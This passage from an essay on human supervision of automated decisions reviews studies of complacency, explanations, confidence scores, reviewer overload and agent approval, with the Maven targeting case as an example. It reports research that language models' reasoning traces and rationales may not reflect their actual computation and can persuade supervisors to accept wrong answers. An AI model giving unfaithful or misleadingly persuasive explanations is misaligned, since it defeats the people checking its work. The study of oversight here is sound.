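Such an experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose doctors accept 50% of the wrong readings from the supposed network and 40% of those from the supposed rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong readings in each group. If each doctor saw 12 wrong readings, that would mean about 32 doctors per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Cusacovich and colleagues had only 98 such decisions in total.

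Even a clear result would show only the effect of doctors' beliefs about the program. A network may also make different mistakes from a set of rules, and some of them may be harder to notice. To test that, the researchers would replace the invented readings with real ones from a rule-based program and a network, choose cases so that both were wrong equally often, and give both the same label. They could then let some of the doctors look up the rule behind each rule-based reading. If those doctors caught more of the rule-based program's errors than doctors who saw only the readings, the difference would measure how many more errors a supervisor misses when there is no rule to look up.

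## Does a more accurate system make supervision worse, and when does that stop mattering?

If a system errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, a supervisor who accepts half of its wrong answers lets through 50 mistakes. If the system errs in 1%, the same supervisor lets through five. Weak supervision should therefore do less harm as systems improve. But if people also check a more accurate system less carefully, they lose some of that gain, perhaps all of it.

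Zerilli and colleagues expect people to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, and to stay complacent even after it passes the better-than-human threshold. They argue that complacency no longer matters past that threshold because almost no mistakes remain to catch. One of their examples is a car's automatic transmission, which drivers don't supervise.

This leaves an organisation three options for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. It can use a less reliable tool that nobody will trust blindly, automate only parts of the decision and leave people real work in the rest, or wait for a system that is almost perfectly reliable. It can also combine these, for example by automating only the parts that such a system can handle.

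Zerilli and colleagues defend choosing a less reliable tool when it uses information or methods the person lacks, as with software that predicts reoffending from patterns in very large databases. They still urge great caution, partly because such tools improve, and a judge who rightly distrusted an early version may come to rely on a later one without noticing the change.

### Do people check a reliable system less?

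Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2004 conference paper by Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson for the finding that people generally detect more of a system's failures when it is less reliable. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments with similar results. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated display for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with a highly reliable system. Participants who trusted automation more also monitored it less well.

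Less reliable tools seem to reduce the control problem without removing it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who did the work manually. Choudhury's participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations from a system that was wrong more often than right.

Some experiments found no effect of reliability on error detection. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well at all three levels. The kind of failure mattered more, as participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Each participant watched displays at all three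 levels, so they may have formed one opinion of the whole set instead of adjusting their checking to each display.

That explanation does not obviously fit the results of *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. People trusted highly reliable advice more, accepted it more often when it was right, and decided faster. Despite their greater trust, they rejected about the same share of wrong advice as they did with a less reliable system.

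Even where people do check less, they may not be at fault. In another paper, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how an ideal monitor would divide attention and concluded that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied this model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the ideal but improved over time. They considered this inconsistent with blaming complacency for those people's poor performance.

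Most of these experiments used systems far less reliable than the ones that worry Zerilli and colleagues. A display that is 95% reliable fails once in 20 times on average, so the person watching it has regular reminders to stay alert. Failures that occur once in 10,000 cases are hard to study in a laboratory, because most participants would never see one. Bailey's second experiment came closer to this rarity, with a single failure over three sessions.

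### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tested whether a better system can lead to worse decisions. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua was a researcher, still presented the experiment as part of its foundational research in 2026.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose which applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. One group worked alone. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32.

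| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | none to follow | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made the correct decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the 75% AI had a larger advantage, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

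The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the better AI did not make them noticeably less diligent than people working alone. The worse AI made recruiters spend about 50% longer. Ethan Mollick misses this distinction in a book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, where he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "lower-quality AI or no AI at all". Recruiters with the better AI were about two points more accurate than those without AI, although that difference could also be due to chance.

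Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the groups received different descriptions. One said the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other said the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did.

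His main objection is that the recruiters deferred too little. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, but their interventions lowered this to 74%. They also wrongly overruled the perfect AI in about 15% of cases. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones did.

Dell'Acqua uses a cost-benefit calculation, much like Moray and Inagaki's, to explain the expected harm from better AI. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by making an effort, and that avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to them as a correct decision. The recruiter will make the effort only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI errs in 12% of cases and the recruiter can't tell which, they check everything and make no mistakes. If it errs in 8%, they check nothing and get 8% wrong.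 An AI that never errs also leads to no mistakes, so accuracy is lowest somewhere between a useless AI and a perfect one. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's certainty varies from case to case, but accuracy follows the same pattern.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. But recruiters working alone were wrong in about 28% of cases. If they redid the work of an AI that is wrong in 8% of cases and always trusted their own answer, they would do much worse than if they had simply accepted the AI's answers. A person can improve on a good system only by putting effort into recognising its mistakes.

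### Counting the mistakes that remain

Let e be the share of cases in which the system errs, and c the share of those errors that the supervisor catches and corrects. Let w be the share of the system's correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrules. The share of cases that end in a wrong decision is then

$$J = e(1 - c) + (1 - e)w$$

The table works this out for 10,000 cases with invented figures, assuming for now that the supervisor never overrules a correct output.

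| System's error rate (e) | System's errors | Share the supervisor catches (c) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| 8% | 800 | 40% | 480 |
| 2% | 200 | 20% | 160 |

Replacing the 10% system with the 8% one leaves 80 more errors uncaught, because the supervisor's checking worsens faster than the system improves. The supervisor would have to catch half of the 8% system's errors to break even. The 2% system gives the best result of the three, even though the supervisor catches only one in five of its errors. Any replacement with an error rate below 4% would beat the original arrangement even if nobody checked it. Small improvements are therefore riskier than large ones if they make people check much less.

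The experiments give little reason to think this happens often. None of those above shows the share of errors caught falling from 60% to 40% after such a small improvement, and joint performance usually rises with reliability. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, even though recent studies had found that people with such aids fall well short of the best result they could achieve. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, performance also rose and fell with the automation's reliability.

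These results count against deliberately choosing a poor tool. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research in which aids less than about 70–75% reliable could leave people worse off than having no aid. A tool that errs often enough to keep its supervisor suspicious may not help, unless it contributes something the supervisor could not get otherwise.

Overruling correct outputs matters more as systems improve. The supervisor of the system with a 2% error rate catches 40 errors in 10,000 cases. If the same person also overrules 41 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which is fewer than one in 200, supervision adds more errors than it removes.

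Dell'Acqua's recruiters went far beyond that. Per 100 applications, the 85% AI made about 15 errors. Judging from how often recruiters followed it and how often they decided correctly, they corrected about eight of these errors but overruled about 18 correct recommendations. This calculation is rough, since for the 75% AI it implies that recruiters corrected nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time by themselves.

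The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how ignored warnings can limit the benefit of better software. If a program flagged 95 of every 100 dangerous medicines and its users behaved like the students in that experiment, they would prescribe about eight of the 95 despite the alerts, and about four of the five that the program missed. Most of the dangerous prescriptions would then come from users ignoring correct warnings. Even if the program flagged all 100, users would still prescribe about eight of them.

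### When does complacency become harmless?

"Better than human" compares a system with a person working alone. If the person errs in 10% of cases and the system in 2%, accepting every output leaves 200 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. On average, deferring completely to the system is then safer than working without it.

But the harm from complacency depends on how much an alert supervisor could add to the system. Suppose an alert supervisor would catch half of the 200 errors and overrule no correct decisions. A complacent supervisor who catches none leaves twice as many errors, even though the system is far better than a person. Complacency is harmless only if an alert supervisor would achieve little more, either because hardly any errors remain or because people can't recognise the ones that do.

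Zerilli and colleagues use "near perfect" and "better than human" almost interchangeably, but a system can be better than human without being near perfect. They suggest that software for predicting court cases may be approaching the threshold. One such system predicted rulings of the US Supreme Court with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, but it was still wrong in a quarter of cases. A lawyer who could recognise even some of those errors would be useful, unless complacency kept them from looking.

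Their claim is more convincing for nearly perfect systems. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the argument that it is acceptable for people to lose speed at mental arithmetic because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They do not think this applies to language models, which are not yet reliable across the many tasks people use them for.

According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators place too much trust even in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. This fits the prediction that complacency persists when systems are extremely reliable. The harm depends on how widely the system is used and how much damage each failure can do. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous operation, so a single pilot would almost certainly never see a failure. But 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000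 hours a year would have about three failures a year, and their crews would not expect them.

### Better than whom, on which cases?

A system that is more accurate than a person on average can also be less accurate on a particular group of cases. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 500 come from a new scanner. A radiologist working alone errs in 10% of scans, whether or not they come from the new scanner. The system errs in 2% of all scans but in 30% of those from the new scanner, because of distribution shift.

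| Errors per year (illustrative) | Radiologist alone | System alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 scans from the old scanner | 950 | 50 |
| 500 scans from the new scanner | 50 | 150 |
| All 10,000 scans | 1,000 | 200 |

If the radiologist always defers to the system, the hospital makes four-fifths fewer errors, but patients scanned on the new scanner are three times as likely to get a wrong result as they were before. If the radiologist alone read the 500 scans from the new scanner and the system handled the rest, only 100 errors would remain. The hospital can arrange this only if it knows that the new scanner is the problem. A radiologist who has seen the system get 99.5% of the old scanner's images right has little reason to suspect that it does worse on the new scanner's.

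Whoever measures the error rate decides which cases count. If the developer collected its test cases before the new scanner arrived, it would report an error rate of about 0.5%, which would be accurate for those cases but badly misleading for scans from the new machine. The hospital could test its own scans, but collecting enough cases from a small group takes a long time. Even if the system makes no mistakes, showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases. The hospital would need that many, each with a trustworthy answer, for every scanner or group of patients it wanted to be sure about.

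Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on which people it is compared with. It may outperform the average radiologist but not the best one, or a hurried radiologist but not one with time to consult a colleague. It should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, working under their usual conditions.

By 2026, AI systems outperform professionals on many sets of test cases. GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and much stronger models have appeared since. But those were written cases, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. A doctor in a clinic has to do that first, and a model that sees only the doctor's summary lacks any information the doctor left out.

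Performance also depends on what the user asks. GPT-4o usually left out the dangerous second finding in Shin's cases unless Shin asked for all significant findings. A test that always asked for all significant findings would make the model look nearly perfect, but doctors who asked a narrower question would get much worse answers. Even the Swedish mammography trial does not show that its program has passed the threshold, because it measured radiologists working with the program, not the program alone.

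A system that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Tan and colleagues discuss "silent reliability degradation", in which a system gets worse without any explicit sign and its operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors. In the hospital example, if half of the scans came from the new scanner, the system's overall error rate would rise from 2% to about 15%, even though the software had not changed. The radiologist alone would then make fewer errors than the system.

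Supervisors can also become worse at catching errors as they come to rely on a system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A trial in the first week of use could therefore overestimate the share of errors that supervisors will catch a year later. Spatola recommends testing people after repeated exposure to a system and monitoring over-reliance once it is in use.

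The human standard can also fall. If radiologists who always work with a program become worse at reading images without it, the program could become more accurate than they are without making fewer mistakes. To notice this, a hospital would have to measure its radiologists' unaided accuracy before introducing the program and again afterwards.

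## Do explanations and confidence scores help the supervisor find errors?

A supervisor with limited time should check the outputs most likely to be wrong, but a network's score does not show which ones those are. To help, developers offer explanations, which give a reason for the output that the supervisor can examine, and confidence scores, which estimate how likely the output is to be right.

### What the common explanations show

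A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. One method covers a small patch of an X-ray, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for every patch. Grad-CAM, which is widely used, instead makes the map from the network's internal numbers.

Feature weights do the same for words or named facts. A method called LIME deletes random words from a text many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used LIME on a network that judges whether hotel reviews are fake. In one example, the words LIME highlighted as signs of a fake included "Monaco", "I" and "the", which give a reader little to check.

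Other programs show similar past cases with their recorded diagnoses, so a doctor can judge whether the resemblance matters. Language models can write a rationale in ordinary prose.

Any of these explanations may fail to reflect what drove the output. A heat map shows where a network was sensitive but not what it detected there, so a bright area over the heart could mean that the network responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker. LIME's formula only approximates the network, and it relies on texts with missing words, which the network may handle differently from normal ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, cite researchers who randomised a network's weights and found that some kinds of heat map barely changed. Those maps could not have shown much about what the network had learned.

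A language model writes its rationale like any other text, by producing likely words. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of the hospital's metal token in the corner of the X-ray. If a doctor asks for its reason, it may still describe a cloudy patch in the lung, because medical texts usually justify the diagnosis that way. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these "reasoning traces" need not reflect the computation behind the answer. The paper also describes an experiment in which people who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself trusted it as much as a genuine one.

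### Heat maps in front of doctors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

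| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The apparent gain from heat maps with the biased model was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have undone more than half of the damage or none of it.

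The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. But to use that evidence, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia.

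Heat maps added little even for specialists using an ordinary model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point increase with the heat map could be due to chance.

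Training might help doctors read heat maps, but only if the maps of wrong outputs look different from those of right ones. Chapagai and colleagues looked for such a difference without involving any readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, since a network that responds to something outside the chest has probably made an error.

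In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heat maps lowered it only to 50.3%. On the NIH images, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every finding. Combining heat maps with confidence was at best negligibly better than using confidence alone. A heat map centred on the chest is therefore weak evidence that a finding is right, though a radiologist might notice things this measure ignores, such as a bright spot over the wrong lung.

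### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together. About 100 online workers in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced it, accuracy was 88%.

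Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such disappointing results. Like Dell'Acqua, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. A short beer review takes only a few seconds to read, so highlighting words in it saves little time.

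One experiment used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, told participants which of four exits was the true one. Half of the 340 participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were hard work to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Another 170 people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawing. The directions were tedious to follow, and these people accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation.

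The drawn path worked because anyone who followed it could see every mistake, and following it was easier than solving the maze. An X-ray network's heat map has neither property. If it highlights a cloudy patch, the radiologist still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia, which is the original task.

### Written rationales from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone and the others received advice from GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

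Other figures from Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those with little or no explanation followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The model also gave the right diagnosis more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice, or from greater willingness to accept good advice.

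Showing alternatives evidently does not guarantee that people will consider them. Radiologists who got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people detected more of an AI's errors on LSAT questions when they saw its rationales. They gave 80 people ten questions each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its rationales corrected 47.5%. The second group also agreed with more of the right answers, and its overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%.

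Explanations did not help people solve visual puzzles, in which they work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. The difference between the visual puzzles and the LSAT questions is consistent with the maze results. A reader can check a verbal argument against the text of an LSAT question, but checking a description of shapes may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

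Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check the AI's answers. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. The figures for wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy rates.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
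| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table partly contradicts this, since both raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. But neither made people better at rejecting wrong answers. Arguments on both sides may have done so, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point difference could be due to chance.

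Rationales can influence people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2025 study with 3,000 human ratings, reports that arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, even when the question needed only common sense.

To benefit from explanations, people may need to find out when one has misled them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses that evidence. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone in experiments that gave people explanations and told them afterwards whether they had been right, but tended to do worse in experiments that gave explanations without this feedback. The experiments also differed in other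 ways, so feedback may not be the cause. A radiologist who clears a scan often gets no prompt feedback, because a missed tumour may take months or years to come to light.

### What does 99% confidence mean?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort outputs into bands of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

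$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

Here n is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in band b, a_b is the share of those that are correct, and c_b is their average stated confidence. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. For 600 of them, the average confidence is 95% and 90% are correct. For the other 400, the average confidence is 70% and 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so stated confidence and accuracy differ by seven percentage points on average.

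Confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error without helping anyone find mistakes. The illustrative hospital system that errs in 2% of all scans but 30% of those from a new scanner could state 98% confidence for every scan. Its expected calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not help the radiologist choose which scans to check, and 98% would be far too high for scans from the new scanner.

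Confidence can also be high on an input unlike anything in the training data. A network that chooses between two classes commonly computes a raw score for each, z₁ and z₂, and converts the difference into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

If the scores differ by 5, p is 0.993. Nothing in this formula measures how familiar the input is. Suppose that in a very simple network the difference equals a measure of how cloudy the lungs look, and that this measure ranged from −2 to 2 in the training images. The cloudiest training image gets an 88% probability of pneumonia. If a faulty scanner produces an image that measures 5, the network gives it a 99.3% probability, higher than for any image it was trained on.

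Bansal and colleagues say that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. They reduced this problem in their own system by adjusting its confidence scores using cases with known answers. The AI misclassified one of the 25 beer reviews with the highest adjusted scores and seven of the other 25. Someone who checked only the less certain half could have found seven of the eight mistakes.

Such adjustments may not hold at another site. Chapagai and colleagues chose a cut-off score for each disease using NIH images. At Stanford, one of their networks still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above most others, but only one of the 121 patients with this condition scored above the cut-off. The two hospitals also labelled their images differently, which may explain part of the failure.

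Chatbots add another difficulty because the confidence they express in words is separate from the probabilities they compute. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on specialised questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would still need to test calibration on its own patients.

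Even a useful confidence score may not improve people's decisions. In Cohen's LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People still could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores.

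### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations usually appear together with the advice, so people may never form a view of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that encourage people to think first. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right about three-quarters of the time. In the first design, people decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

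| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Designs that encourage thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of correct answers people gave when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed the AI less often when it was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a delay or a button.

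Deciding first can also make people stick with their own mistakes. In Cohen's three-step experiment, the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right only about 50% of the time.

These designs also take more time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a list of 100 mammograms. Requiring a full independent reading of each one would remove much of the labour saving that a hospital might have bought the program for. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the three designs as more complex than immediate advice. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose the most popular design could get one of the less safe ones.

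The extra time may be easier to justify in training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching method in which trainee doctors state their own diagnostic reasoning before they see the AI's advice.

Warning people about possible system errors can be a quick way to make them check more. This worked in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on choosing job applicants, whereas telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not. But more suspicion does not always mean better judgement. In a study by He and colleagues, people practised correcting an AI's explanations. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust the AI, but they relied on it less instead.

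### Would readable models be better?

One way to avoid explanations that may misrepresent the network is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In Caruana's readable pneumonia model, the points for asthma are part of the calculation, so they cannot misrepresent it. Bansal and colleagues cite this kind of model as a successful example of an explanation that informs people instead of merely convincing them.

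The case is strongest for serious decisions that depend on a moderate number of named facts, such as whether to admit a patient or release a prisoner, and weakest for decisions based on images.

People also over-trusted readable expert systems. Lyell's students, for example, obeyed false alerts that they could have looked up. Vasconcelos's account suggests why readability may not be enough, since a supervisor who expects the advice to be right gains little from reading even a clear explanation.

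The case for readable models still holds despite this reply, because someone other than the supervisor can find the fault. A specialist who spends a week examining the pneumonia model can remove the asthma error before any hospital uses it. That protects patients with asthma even if no doctor ever looks at the points, but any errors the specialist missed will remain.

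## What do high volume and long use do to the people who supervise?

Most of the experiments described so far took a few hours at most and gave each person fewer than 100 cases. At work, a supervisor may get thousands of outputs from the same system and use it for years. The supervisor may have too little time to follow the system (the capacity problem) or may gradually lose the skill to correct it (the currency problem).

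### How many seconds does each decision get?

Suppose r supervisors each have h hours to check n outputs. The average time for each output is

$$t = \frac{r \times h}{n}$$

A system that draws on large datasets can increase its number of outputs tenfold almost at once, but hiring and training ten times as many supervisors takes years. If the staff stays the same, supervisors have a tenth of the time for each output.

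The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, shows how large n can become. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

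The 86 seconds describe the pace of the strikes, not the time available to review each target, because staff reviewed the targets beforehand and many could work at once. They had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. If that meant three 12-hour days, one person reviewing every target would have had about two minutes for each, while ten people sharing the work would have had about 22. The difference matters because US Central Command had reportedly cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

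One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, but other counts are higher. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

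The site had once belonged to a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who compile target lists. They say the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this fixed site had probably been on a list for a long time.

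If they are right, Maven may have had little to do with choosing the target. Over-reliance could still have weakened the review, because some military personnel reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated information. Palantir says this was not Maven's role.

The target also passed several human reviews, by intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching an error. If they check independently, only about 3% of errors get past all five. If they all rely on the same database entry, an error in that entry may get past every one of them. Independent evidence existed, since the school had its own website and satellite images showed a playground and new walls. Looking for such evidence takes time, so a reviewer with 1,000 targets is more likely to skip the search. But none of these reports gives the time anyone spent on the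 school, so they do not establish that reviewers missed the error because they were rushed.

This kind of overload is older than deep learning. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow the trades in real time, so they watched summaries, and missed more trades while working out what the summaries meant. Systems like Maven bring the same problem to decisions that people used to prepare one at a time.

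### Agents that keep asking for permission

A mammogram classifier produces one score per examination, whereas an AI agent, a program usually built on a language model, carries out a task in many steps. An agent fixing a software bug might read 20 files, change four of them, run tests and delete old data. Its user may see the agent's plan, a long account of its reasoning, the commands it ran and the changed code, and may have to approve some steps before the agent continues.

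Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. The user has to judge each step while remembering the plan and what the agent has already done. The user is also trying to finish their own work, which every minute of supervision delays.

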